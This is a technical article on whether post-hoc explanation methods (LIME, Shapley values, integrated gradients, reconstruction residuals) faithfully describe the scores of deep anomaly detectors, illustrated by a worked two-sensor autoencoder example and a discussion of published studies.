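# How faithful post-hoc explanations of deep anomaly detectors are, from model-agnostic and model-internal methods

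## Anomaly scores and the methods that explain them

Anomaly detection looks for observations that do not fit the normal pattern of the data, such as a fraudulent card payment, a tumour on a scan or a failing pump in a factory. A deep anomaly detector uses a neural network to give each input an anomaly score, a single number that is higher for more abnormal inputs. An operator sets a threshold, and the detector flags any input that scores above it.

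Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, describe a detector they built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for telemetry from a soil-moisture satellite and the Mars rover Curiosity. Spacecraft have thousands of telemetry channels, and the researchers point out that an alarm is of limited value to the engineers who receive it if it gives no hint of what went wrong.

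Anomaly scores are usually explained with an attribution, which gives every input feature (a sensor, a pixel, a field in an accounting record) a number for its part in the score. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, review the methods that produce these numbers post hoc, meaning for a detector that is already trained and that the explainer does not change. *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (2026) presents an explainer that meets this last condition for AddGraph, a network that looks for suspicious edges in a graph that changes over time. The explanation code recomputed the score of every flagged edge, and the results matched the original scores to ten decimal places.

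A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the detection, though it cannot harm it. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the detector computes, whether or not it identifies the real cause of the anomaly.

### How a detector arrives at a score

Labelled anomalies are scarce and rarely cover all the ways in which things can go wrong. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that a detector therefore usually learns only from normal data, or from unlabelled data believed to be mostly normal. Normal data follow a density $p^+(x)$, and an anomaly is a point where that density is at or below some small value. Any quantity that rises as the density falls can serve as an anomaly score, such as $-\log p^+(x)$. Many deep detectors never estimate the density. They compute an easier quantity that should also rise where the density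 is low, and an explanation method has to explain that quantity.

Nobody shows the network a fault during such training, let alone tells it which feature was to blame. Any division of the score among the features therefore has to come from the way the score happens to be built. (If undetected anomalies slip into the training data, the learned boundary stretches to take them in, and the score becomes a poorer guide still.)

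The threshold is a separate and more practical choice. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a fraud office whose analysts can handle only a limited number of alarms a day, so it wants that many of the highest scores. A card company that blocks cards automatically must instead limit its false alarms. Moving the threshold changes which inputs need an explanation, but not their scores.

Autoencoders are among the earliest neural detectors and still among the most common. An encoder squeezes the input $x$ into a short code, and a decoder expands the code into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both so that $\hat{x}$ comes out close to $x$, on average, over the normal data. The short code matters: without some restriction of this kind the network could simply copy its input and would learn nothing. With it, the network has room only for the regularities that normal data share, and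 an input that breaks them comes back altered. The score is the reconstruction error,

$$s(x)=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2 .$$

The difference $x_i-\hat{x}_i$ is the residual of feature $i$. Since the score is already a sum with one term per feature, squared residuals are the explanation that takes the least computation. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) includes them among its explanations as an "error map". But every $\hat{x}_i$ is computed from the same code, which depends on all the features, so a large residual at feature $i$ need not come from that feature's value.

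*Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places variational autoencoders, diffusion models and many detectors based on generative adversarial networks in the same family, because they too can score an input by how badly they reconstruct it. All of these detectors rely on reconstructing anomalies badly, but Ruff and colleagues warn that some anomalies are reconstructed well.

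Deep support vector data description, or Deep SVDD, does away with the reconstruction. A network $\phi$ maps each input to a point in an abstract feature space, and training pulls the points for normal inputs towards a centre $c$. The score is the squared distance from that centre,

$$s(x)=\|\phi(x)-c\|^2 ,$$

which *One-Class Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Graphs* (2025) uses to look for attacks on computer networks. To place the centre, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), one first trains an autoencoder on normal data and averages the codes. One then discards the decoder and goes on training the encoder, now to make the mean squared distance small. There is a degenerate solution to guard against, a network that sends every input to $c$ and scores everything zero. Some versions also learn a radius, as *Interpretable Maximum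 Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes, and flag whatever lands outside the resulting sphere.

Deep SVDD measures distance in feature space rather than input space, so no component of $\phi(x)-c$ corresponds to a particular sensor or pixel. Because the detector has no residuals in the input features, an explainer must either propagate the score back through the network or treat the network as a black box.

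When data arrive in order, a detector can predict the next value instead of reconstructing the input. Hundman and colleagues trained a separate LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next, for each channel of spacecraft telemetry. Each LSTM uses the channel's recent values and the commands sent to the spacecraft to predict the next value $\hat{y}$, and the error is $e=|y-\hat{y}|$. Abrupt but harmless changes in telemetry cause spikes in the error, so the system smooths the errors before comparing them with a threshold. It sets the threshold $z$ standard deviations above the mean of the smoothed errors, where values of $z$ between two and ten worked well. It picks the $z$ for which removing all errors above the threshold would most reduce the mean and spread of the errors, with a penalty for flagging too much.

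They chose one model per channel partly so that engineers could trace an alarm to its channel without further work. Knowing the channel does not explain why the prediction was off. The new reading may be unusual, or the earlier readings and commands used to make the prediction may have been unusual.

*ODE* (2016) describes another detector of this family, LSTM-AD, whose network predicts several steps ahead, so each reading has several errors, one for each earlier step that predicted it. A Gaussian distribution fitted to the errors on normal data assigns these errors a single likelihood, and a low likelihood marks an anomaly. The squared errors need not add up to the score, because if the Gaussian includes correlations between the errors, the effect of one error on the likelihood depends on the others.

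### What an explainer needs access to

Tritscher and colleagues sort explainers by their access to the training data and to the detector. The scheme below is a slightly finer version of theirs.

| Access needed | Examples | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and the flagged input, but not the detector | COIN | Fits any detector, but consults none |
| Queries: an input goes in, a score comes out | LIME, Kernel SHAP | Model-agnostic |
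| The reconstruction or prediction behind the score | Residuals | Model-internal |
| Gradients of the score | Plain gradients, integrated gradients | Model-internal |
| Weights and layers | Layer-wise relevance propagation, Deep SHAP | Model-internal |

COIN (contextual outlier interpretation) finds the normal training points nearest to the flagged input, fits linear boundaries that separate them from it, and turns the weights of those boundaries into an attribution. It uses nothing from the detector except the flag, so it would give the same explanation for two detectors that flagged the same input for different reasons. The explanation is faithful to either detector only if COIN's distance measure happens to resemble that detector's.

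Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and used "model-agnostic" for an explainer that treats the model as a black box. SHAP has both model-agnostic and model-internal versions. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, and Deep SHAP, which saves computation by passing contributions backwards through the layers of a network. Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards, starting with the whole score at the output and redistributing it at each layer, with the total unchanged, until it reaches the input.

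Explanation methods described as needing only queries to the model can also need its training data. In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, Idé and Abe (2023) call a model doubly black-box when its user has neither its internals nor its training data. This happens in building management, for instance, where different vendors supply different parts of a system. They argue that LIME still works in this situation but Shapley values do not, because the standard way to compute them averages over training data to fill in omitted features. Using a single reference input instead avoids the need for training data, but someone has to choose that input.

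Integrated gradients can be classed as either model-specific or model-agnostic. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) lists them with the model-specific methods, while Idé and Abe count them among the methods one could apply to a black box. Anyone can estimate a gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time and querying the detector again, but with 100 features and 50 points along a path, this takes about 5,000 queries. Software with access to the network can compute each gradient in one backward pass. This is the natural choice for a deep detector, and it makes integrated gradients a model-internal method in that setting.

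Model-agnostic methods explain the function a detector computes, while model-internal methods explain the particular network that computes it. A model-agnostic explainer uses only a detector's scores, so two detectors that give every input the same score get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. An internal method may give them different ones. Ruff and colleagues show how to rewrite some detectors that are not neural networks as exactly equivalent networks, so that layer-wise relevance propagation can explain them. They add that more than one equivalent network may exist, and that the explanation depends on which one is chosen. It is not obvious which of these explanations should be called faithful.

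### Four basic attributions

Let $x$ be the flagged input, with $d$ features. Most networks cannot accept an input with missing features, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value with the one from a reference input $r$. For a set $K$ of features, let $c_K$ be the composite input that keeps the values of $x$ on $K$ and takes the values of $r$ everywhere else.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a surrogate, a simple linear model that imitates the detector near $x$, and reads off its slopes. In the notation of Tritscher and colleagues, lightly adapted, it looks for slopes $w$ and an intercept $b$ that solve

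$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(s(z)-b-w\cdot z'\bigr)^2+\Omega(w).$$

Here $z$ runs over a sample of composite inputs, and the binary vector $z'$ records which features each one keeps. The weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks with the distance $D$ between $z$ and the flagged input $x$, so closer composites count for more. The last term, $\Omega(w)$, penalises complicated surrogates, such as those with many non-zero slopes. The attribution to feature $i$ is $w_i$, the amount added to the surrogate's output when feature $i$ switches from its reference value to its actual value.

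Whether it raises the detector's score by 3 depends on how well the linear explanation fits the detector. Ribeiro and colleagues aim only for local fidelity, which means agreement with the model near $x$. They concede that if the model is highly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among the players. For a detector the players are the features and the winnings are the score. Start from the reference and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in random order. Each switch changes the score by some amount, and the Shapley value of a feature is the average of its changes over all possible orders:

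$$\phi_i=\sum_{K\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|K|!\,(d-|K|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[s(c_{K\cup\{i\}})-s(c_K)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all the features. The fraction is just the share of orders in which the features in $K$, and no others, come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee argued for this formula with a uniqueness theorem. For a given definition of removing a feature, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions and the score of the reference add up to the score of $x$. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, regardless of which other features are present, its attribution does not shrink.

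The proviso matters because the theorem holds for any way of removing features, good or bad. Lundberg and Lee define the score of a partial input as the model's expected output given the features that remain. To compute it, they assume that the features are independent, which allows an average over training data, and optionally that the model is linear, which allows a single reference input. Both assumptions fit poorly with a detector that works by learning, often non-linearly, how the features depend on one another.

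Computing Shapley values exactly requires scoring all $2^d$ composites, more than a million for 20 features. Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of composites, using a weighted regression much like LIME's.

The gradient asks for much less. It is the list of slopes of the score at the flagged input itself,

$$g_i=\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

and it needs no reference and no surrogate. Its absolute value often goes by the name of saliency, and many people multiply the signed gradient by the input to get a less noisy picture. What it measures is sensitivity: how fast the score would change if feature $i$ moved slightly. That is not the same as how much of the score feature $i$ accounts for. The gradient also depends on units, and a pressure in pascals gets a thousandth of the slope that the same pressure gets in kilopascals.

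There is a further trouble with flat regions. Take a score with a single feature that rises in step with $x$ and stops at 1, so that $s(x)=\min(x,1)$. At $x=3$ the gradient is zero, although the score of 1 is entirely due to that feature. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, deal with this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input and multiplying by the distance that each feature travels:

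$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r+\alpha(x-r)\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, with reference 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. Its average is therefore 1/3, and the attribution is $3\times 1/3=1$, the full score. In general, the integrated gradients of all the features add up to $s(x)-s(r)$, as Shapley values computed with a single reference do. The attributions also no longer depend on the features' units, because the factor $x_i-r_i$ cancels the unit in the gradient, but the method again requires a reference.

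### Two sensors, one of them faulty

A detector small enough to work by hand makes it possible to compare such attributions without any estimation error. Suppose that two sensors measure the same quantity. The quantity varies, but in normal operation the readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree apart from a little noise, so the training data lie close to the line $x_1=x_2$. Train a linear autoencoder on them, with a code that consists of one number. As Ruff and colleagues note, such a network recovers the same subspace as principal component analysis, the classical method for finding the directions in which data vary most. For these data the subspace is the line itself, and the reconstruction of any input is the nearest point on it, which has both coordinates equal to the mean of the two readings:

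$$\hat{x}_1=\hat{x}_2=\frac{x_1+x_2}{2},\qquad s(x)=\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{2}.$$

A gap of 0.1 between the sensors, a plausible amount of noise, gives a score of 0.005. The level of the readings does not affect the score, so (5, 5) and (0, 0) both score zero.

Now suppose the true value of the quantity is 1, but sensor 1 breaks and reads 3. The input is (3, 1) and the reconstruction is (2, 2). The residuals are 1 and −1, so the score, the sum of their squares, is 2. This is 400 times the score that the noise produced.

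For the Shapley value, we use (0, 0) as the reference. Zero is a common default, and it seems suitable here because the detector scores (0, 0) as perfectly normal. With two features, there are four composites.

| Readings kept from the flagged input | Composite input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Sensor 1 | (3, 0) | 4.5 |
| Sensor 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Both | (3, 1) | 2 |

There are only two orders in which to switch the readings on. If sensor 1 goes first, it raises the score from 0 to 4.5; if it goes second, it raises the score from 0.5 to 2. Sensor 2 raises the score from 0 to 0.5 when it goes first, and lowers it from 4.5 to 2 when it goes second. Averaging the two orders gives

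$$\phi_1=\frac{4.5+1.5}{2}=3,\qquad \phi_2=\frac{0.5-2.5}{2}=-1 .$$

The attribution is (3, −1). Both the attribution and the squared residuals sum to 2, as local accuracy requires, so local accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them.

The residuals attribute the anomaly equally to the broken sensor and the working one. The Shapley values attribute more than the entire score to sensor 1 and indicate that sensor 2 made the input look more normal than it otherwise would have. An engineer using the Shapley values would go straight to the broken sensor. Yet the Shapley values distinguish between two sensors that the detector's formula treats identically, since swapping the readings to (1, 3) leaves the score at 2.

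## Deciding which quantity the explanation must be faithful to

The Shapley values (3, −1) pointed the engineer to the broken sensor, but only by luck. If the true value had been 3 and sensor 2 had broken and read 1, the input would still have been (3, 1). The detector's score and the Shapley values would have been the same, so the engineer would have taken apart sensor 1, which was working.

No faithful explanation can reveal which sensor broke, because the score depends on the readings only through the difference $x_1-x_2$, and a difference of 2 fits a high reading from sensor 1 exactly as well as a low reading from sensor 2. The evidence that separates the two cases, such as a third sensor or a maintenance log, lies outside the detector. An explanation that seems to identify the broken sensor relies on something other than the detector. Here it relied on the reference (0, 0), which always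 gives the larger of two positive readings the larger Shapley value.

### Faithful but wrong

An explanation is correct if it identifies the real cause of the anomaly. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) show that an explanation can be faithful to the anomaly score and still be incorrect. They simulated two sensors whose normal readings follow a Gaussian distribution with correlation 0.8. Their score for any set of sensors is the negative logarithm of the normal density of those sensors' readings, so they could compute exact Shapley values without a reference. They added a constant to sensor 2 in half of 20 million simulated samples and never changed sensor 1. They declared sensor 1 faulty whenever its Shapley value exceeded a threshold. As the constant grew from 1 to 20, the probability of wrongly blaming sensor 1 rose towards one.

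The algebra shows why. Let both sensors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, let sensor 1 read its normal mean, and let sensor 2 be off by a large amount $a$. Apart from constants, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=\frac{a^2}{4\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{a^2}{4\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{2-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

With $\rho=0.8$, the healthy sensor gets about a third of the total. The total grows with $a^2$, so this third eventually passes any fixed threshold. Sensor 2 still gets about twice as much, so an engineer who compared the two would pick the right one. These numbers are faithful to the score, which reflects how improbable sensor 1's reading is under the normal distribution, given sensor 2's reading.

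Blum and colleagues also tried scoring sensor 1 only by how improbable its own reading was, and the rate of false blame stayed flat however large the fault in sensor 2. They prove that this simpler test is identical to the Shapley test when the sensors are independent. But it would not help explain an anomaly like (3, 1), where each reading may be ordinary and only their disagreement is strange.

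Supervised models have the same difficulty. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) is about features that are statistically independent of the target but improve the prediction when combined with others, for instance because the model can use them to subtract noise. In its simulations, various explanation methods assigned importance to such features. The working sensor in the two-sensor detector has a similar role, because its reading is fine but the anomaly can't be seen without it.

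*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws a related distinction between attributions that describe the model and those that describe relationships in the data, and argues that the choice should depend on the application. Neither kind would find the broken sensor, because the detector and the normal data are both symmetric between the two sensors.

Researchers can measure both properties on real detectors when they know where the anomalies are. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* does this for six explanation methods on two autoencoders, an ordinary one and a masked one, which learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. An F-score measured how well the highlighted regions located the anomalies. The masked autoencoder's saliency map scored highest, at 0.63, while the ordinary autoencoder's best score was 0.55, from its error map. To measure faithfulness,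 the researchers replaced the highlighted regions with the reconstruction and recorded how far the reconstruction error fell. The masked autoencoder's error map did best on this test when it highlighted only the most anomalous few per cent of the input, so the more correct explanation was not the more faithful one. However, the test somewhat favours error maps, because it inserts the reconstruction exactly where the reconstruction error is largest.

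### Four quantities to explain

"What the detector computes" is still ambiguous, because a detector computes four quantities in turn: a raw output (the reconstruction or prediction), a signed deviation (the observed value minus that output), a score and a flag. Each has its own attribution. The attributions for the two-sensor detector at (3, 1), with reference (0, 0) and a threshold of 1, are given below.

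| Quantity | Value at (0, 0) | Value at (3, 1) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of sensor 1, $\hat{x}_1$ | 0 | 2 | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Signed deviation, $x_1-\hat{x}_1$ | 0 | 1 | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Score | 0 | 2 | (3, −1) |
| Flag (1 if the score exceeds 1) | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |

Every row is exact, yet sensor 2 gets a positive number for the reconstruction, negative numbers for the deviation and the score, and nothing for the flag. Someone who reads the first row as an explanation of the alarm will conclude that both sensors contributed to it. The reconstruction is a particularly poor substitute for the score because it can be large when nothing is wrong. At (5, 5), its attribution is (2.5, 2.5), although the score is zero.

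An explanation of the flag also depends on the threshold. If the threshold is lowered from 1 to 0.3, the detector still flags (3, 1), but it now also flags the composite input (0, 1), whose score is 0.5. The Shapley values for the flag change from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The explanation of an old alarm can therefore change only because the operator lowered the threshold when the staff could handle more alarms.

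Published explanations differ in which quantity they divide up. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) covers attacks that overwrite nuclear reactor signals with old recordings. Its Shapley values explain the score because they divide up the change in a flagged ten-second window's reconstruction error when normal signals replace the suspect ones.

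*Feature-driven anomaly flagging in obscured active galactic nucleus light curves with autoencoders* (2026) describes a less direct approach. The astronomers trained a decision-tree model to predict the autoencoder's reconstruction error from the input features, then applied SHAP to that model. The SHAP values therefore explain the trees' estimate of the error, and they are faithful to the autoencoder only to the extent that the trees reproduce its errors. Even if the trees do this accurately, the SHAP values may not reflect why the autoencoder made those errors.

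### What the numbers should predict

Even after the quantity is chosen, an attribution's faithfulness can't be checked until someone specifies what its numbers should predict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement for this reason. Checking it requires deciding how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model, which inputs to compare with the original, and how to combine the comparisons into an overall judgment.

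An explanation of the two-sensor detector's score at (3, 1) gives each sensor a number, and the correct numbers depend on what they are meant to measure. If they are shares of the change from the reference, they must add up to $s(3,1)-s(0,0)=2$. If they are local sensitivities, they should be the gradient, (2, −2), because a small rise in sensor 1 raises the score by about twice as much, and a small rise in sensor 2 lowers it by about twice as much. If they are the effects of replacing one reading at a time with its reference value, they should be (1.5, −2.5), because replacing sensor 1's reading with 0 lowers the score from 2 to 0.5, and replacing sensor 2's raises it from 2 to 4.5.

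An explanation can describe a change that would remove the flag. With a threshold of 1, lowering sensor 1 from 3 to 2.4 is enough, and so is raising sensor 2 from 1 to 1.6. A single query to the detector shows whether such a change works. This kind of explanation also treats the two sensors alike, as the detector does.

A surrogate has outputs of its own, so a more direct standard is how closely they match the model's. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls this approximation performance.

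One criterion that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, called infidelity, covers both small and large changes to the input:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi\cdot I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, $\phi\cdot I$ is the drop in the score that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. Lower values are better. If the changes are tiny, the gradient (2, −2) is almost perfect. If the change sets sensor 1 to zero, so that $I=(3,0)$, the gradient predicts a drop of 6, but the actual drop is 1.5. The same explanation of the same score can therefore pass or fail depending on which changes the evaluator picks. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity and two other common criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

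The sum condition is the most widely advertised of these standards but one of the weakest, because it is a single equation with one unknown per feature. For the score of 2, even the attribution (20, −18) would satisfy it.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, include in the attribution problem the condition that attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output. They also show that attributions can meet this condition and still mislead. In one example the model is $f(x,y)=y^2$, so $x$ has no effect. Nearly all the data have $x=1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, equally often, and there is one rare record, (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5 and the output for the rare record is 25, which leaves 22.5 to divide. One version of the Shapley value fills in missing features by averaging over the records that agree with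 the known ones. Only the rare record has $x=5$ or $y=5$, so knowing either value raises the expected output to 25. Each feature therefore gets 11.25, and the attributions have the right sum even though half of it goes to $x$.

Sundararajan and Najmi note that if every feature value of an input is unique in the data, this method gives all the features equal attributions, regardless of the model. This is a bad property for explaining anomalies, which tend to have rare values.

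Equal shares can also mislead when the model does use the features. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a credit model in which a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice giving the two main reasons for refusal would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the other two factors alone would lower the log-odds by 4. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so both score zero.

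### The scale of the score

Many detectors could report their score on another scale without changing a single decision. The square root of the two-sensor score is $|x_1-x_2|/\sqrt{2}$. It puts all inputs in the same order, and with the square root of the old threshold it flags exactly the same ones. The four composites now score 0, 2.12, 0.71 and 1.41, in the order used earlier, and the Shapley values become

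$$\phi_1=\frac{2.12+0.71}{2}=1.41,\qquad \phi_2=\frac{0.71-0.71}{2}=0 .$$

On the original scale the attribution was (3, −1), so sensor 2 made the input look more normal. On the new scale it is (1.41, 0), so sensor 2 appears to have no effect on the score. Multiplying a score by 10 multiplies its Shapley values by 10, but a square root shrinks large scores more than small ones, and (3, 0) had by far the largest score of the four composites.

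Roshan and Zafar (2021), in *Utilizing XAI Technique to Improve Autoencoder Based Model*, name the squared error and the absolute error as the most common ways to measure reconstruction error. In the two-sensor detector, the absolute errors sum to $|x_1-x_2|$, which is again the square root up to a constant factor, and the Shapley values are (2, 0). Whether sensor 2 appears in the explanation therefore depends on which error is used, a setting that most users would regard as a detail.

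Integrated gradients, like the Shapley values, give (3, −1) for the original score, but for the square root they give (2.12, −0.71), which keeps the ratio of 3 to −1. The two methods therefore disagree about whether sensor 2 matters for the square root, even though they use the same reference and their attributions have the same sum, 1.41. Integrated gradients keep the ratio here because the gradient has the same direction all along the path from (0, 0), which would usually not be true in a non-linear network. The plain gradient is safer in this respect, because a smooth, increasing change of scale multiplies all its components by the same positive factor and so never changes their ratios. An explanation that gives a change to the input that would remove the flag is also unaffected, provided the threshold is rescaled in the same way as the score.

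The problem also arises outside anomaly detection. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived Shapley values for logit and probit models with two independent features. A logit model produces log-odds, which can be converted to a probability and then, with a threshold, to a yes-or-no decision. They found regions where the sign of a feature's Shapley value, or which feature matters most, depends on which of these three outputs is explained. For example, with a positive intercept and both features at their means, the Shapley values are zero for the log-odds but positive for the probability and the decision.

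In their formulas for the yes-or-no decision, crossing the threshold also adds one half to each feature's Shapley value at once. Two almost identical inputs, one just above the threshold and one just below, can therefore get quite different explanations.

### Signed deviations and the missing observation

Some detectors compare a prediction $f(x)$ with a separately observed value $y$. For example, a model might predict a building's energy use from measurements $x$ such as temperature and humidity. Idé and Abe prove that integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME fail to explain the signed deviation $F(x,y)=f(x)-y$, because their attributions to $x$ stay the same whatever value $y$ takes. They call such methods "deviation-agnostic".

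For integrated gradients, $y$ does not depend on the input features, so

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

everywhere on the path. The integral for the deviation is the integral for the prediction. Averaging over many references does not bring $y$ back.

For Shapley values, let $f_K$ be the expected prediction when only the features in $K$ are known. Each step in the calculation compares the deviation with and without feature $i$:

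$$\bigl(f_{K\cup\{i\}}-y\bigr)-\bigl(f_K-y\bigr)=f_{K\cup\{i\}}-f_K .$$

The observation cancels in every term, and hence in the average.

LIME fits its surrogate to the deviations $f(z)-y$ at nearby points $z$, with squared errors $\bigl(f(z)-y-b-w\cdot z\bigr)^2$. The observation $y$ is the same at every point, so the intercept $b$ absorbs it. The penalty on complicated surrogates applies only to the slopes $w$, so they are the same as if LIME had explained $f$ itself. An earlier paper, *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2021), objected that LIME amounts to assuming that the model is always right.

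For example, suppose $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$ and we want to explain the deviation $f(x)-y$ at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. The prediction is 3. If the observation $y$ is also 3, the deviation is zero and there is nothing to explain. If $y$ is 10, the deviation is −7. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give (2, 1) in both cases, and so do LIME's slopes if the penalty is negligible. The sum condition also holds, because the deviation changes by 3 between the reference and the input whatever $y$ is.

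Idé and Abe confirmed this numerically with the function $f(x)=2\cos(\pi x_1)\sin(\pi x_2)$. At $x=(0.5,0)$, where the function is zero, they tested observations of +1 and −1. LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients produced the same scores for both. Only their own method, likelihood compensation, distinguished the two. It looks for the correction to the input that would make the observation likely.

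The theorems apply to the signed deviation, and few detectors use that as their score. For the squared deviation, the observation no longer cancels:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=2(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1\bigl(f-y\bigr)\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

where the path from the reference $r$ to $x$ supplies the values of $f$ and its derivative. In the linear example this gives (−6, −3) for $y=3$ and (−34, −17) for $y=10$. The size of the attribution now responds to the observation. The ratio is still 2 to 1, because both features share the factor $f-y$ and the slopes of a linear model are constant. With a non-linear model the ratio can change as well.

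The observation 10 is a gross anomaly, yet both features get large negative attributions because they make it less anomalous than it would be at the reference. At the reference (0, 0), the model predicts 0, which is even further from 10, so the squared deviation falls from 100 at the reference to 49 at the input. For the perfectly predicted observation, it falls from 9 to 0, and the features again get negative attributions. In both cases the attributions are faithful to the squared deviation, but they explain why it is lower than at the reference, which an operator would be unlikely to ask.

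The theorems do not fully apply to autoencoders because the observed value is also one of the inputs. In the two-sensor detector, the deviation $x_1-\hat{x}_1$ equals $(x_1-x_2)/2$, and its attribution changes with the reading $x_1$. But if an explainer holds the observed $x_1$ fixed and varies only the network's input, explaining the deviation is the same as explaining $\hat{x}_1$, apart from the sign.

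### Explaining the worst reconstructions

Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, chose to explain the reconstructions. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the flagged input through the autoencoder and sort the features by the size of their residuals. Keep the worst ones until they account for a chosen share of the total error. In their displays this share was 80 per cent.
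2. For each feature $i$ on this list, run Kernel SHAP on the function that returns $\hat{x}_i$, using a background set of 200 records as the reference. This gives every other feature a Shapley value for its part in the reconstruction of $i$.
3. Use the observed value to sort the results. If $x_i$ is greater than $\hat{x}_i$, features with negative values pushed the reconstruction away from the truth, and they "contribute" to the anomaly. Features with positive values "offset" it. If $x_i$ is smaller, the roles are reversed.
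4. Show the largest values in a table, with contributing features in red and offsetting ones in blue.

Their example is a large painkiller prescription for a healthy 30-year-old. The amount is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.01. The patient's age, clean medical history and another prescription five days earlier all push the reconstruction down, so they contribute to the anomaly. A recent car accident pushes it up and offsets the anomaly. A list of residuals would contain only the drug amount and perhaps a few other badly reconstructed fields.

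The method uses the observed value only to compute the residuals and the signs, and it never passes the anomaly score to Kernel SHAP. In the two-sensor detector both residuals have size 1, so the method explains both. With (0, 0) as the whole background set, sensor 1 gets 1.5 for the reconstruction of sensor 2 and contributes to that sensor's error, while sensor 2 gets 0.5 for the reconstruction of sensor 1 and offsets sensor 1's error. Both results are correct for the reconstructions measured from zero, but the values do not add up to the anomaly score and were not designed to.

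Antwarg and colleagues also tried explaining the total reconstruction error directly. In most cases, the features with the highest Shapley values were those with the largest residuals. They preferred the separate explanations because these connect each badly reconstructed feature with the features that influenced it. Roshan and Zafar applied Kernel SHAP to the total error of an autoencoder for network traffic. They used the results to pick 30 features for a new detector, which reached 94 per cent accuracy and beat their two other models. This is evidence that the features were useful for detection, but it only indirectly supports the faithfulness of the explanations.

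Antwarg and colleagues tested their method in four ways. The first test used artificial data with six features, in which $x_5=x_1+x_2$ and $x_6=x_3+x_4$. They set the autoencoders' weights by hand to encode these sums, and made 5,000 anomalies by giving $x_5$ or $x_6$ a random value. For a corrupted $x_5$, the explanations from the three possible versions of the sum should together include $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_5$. Only seven of the 5,000 explanations missed a feature, and using a larger background set corrected those. A second version of this test, with 22 binary features and an autoencoder that learned its weights, produced no mismatches.

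Antwarg and colleagues call this a test of correctness, but in the terms used here it tests faithfulness, because it checks whether the explanation recovers the links inside the network. The expected answer contains all three features in the sum and would be the same if $x_1$ had been corrupted instead. Like the engineer with two sensors, a user would learn which relationship broke but not which value was responsible.

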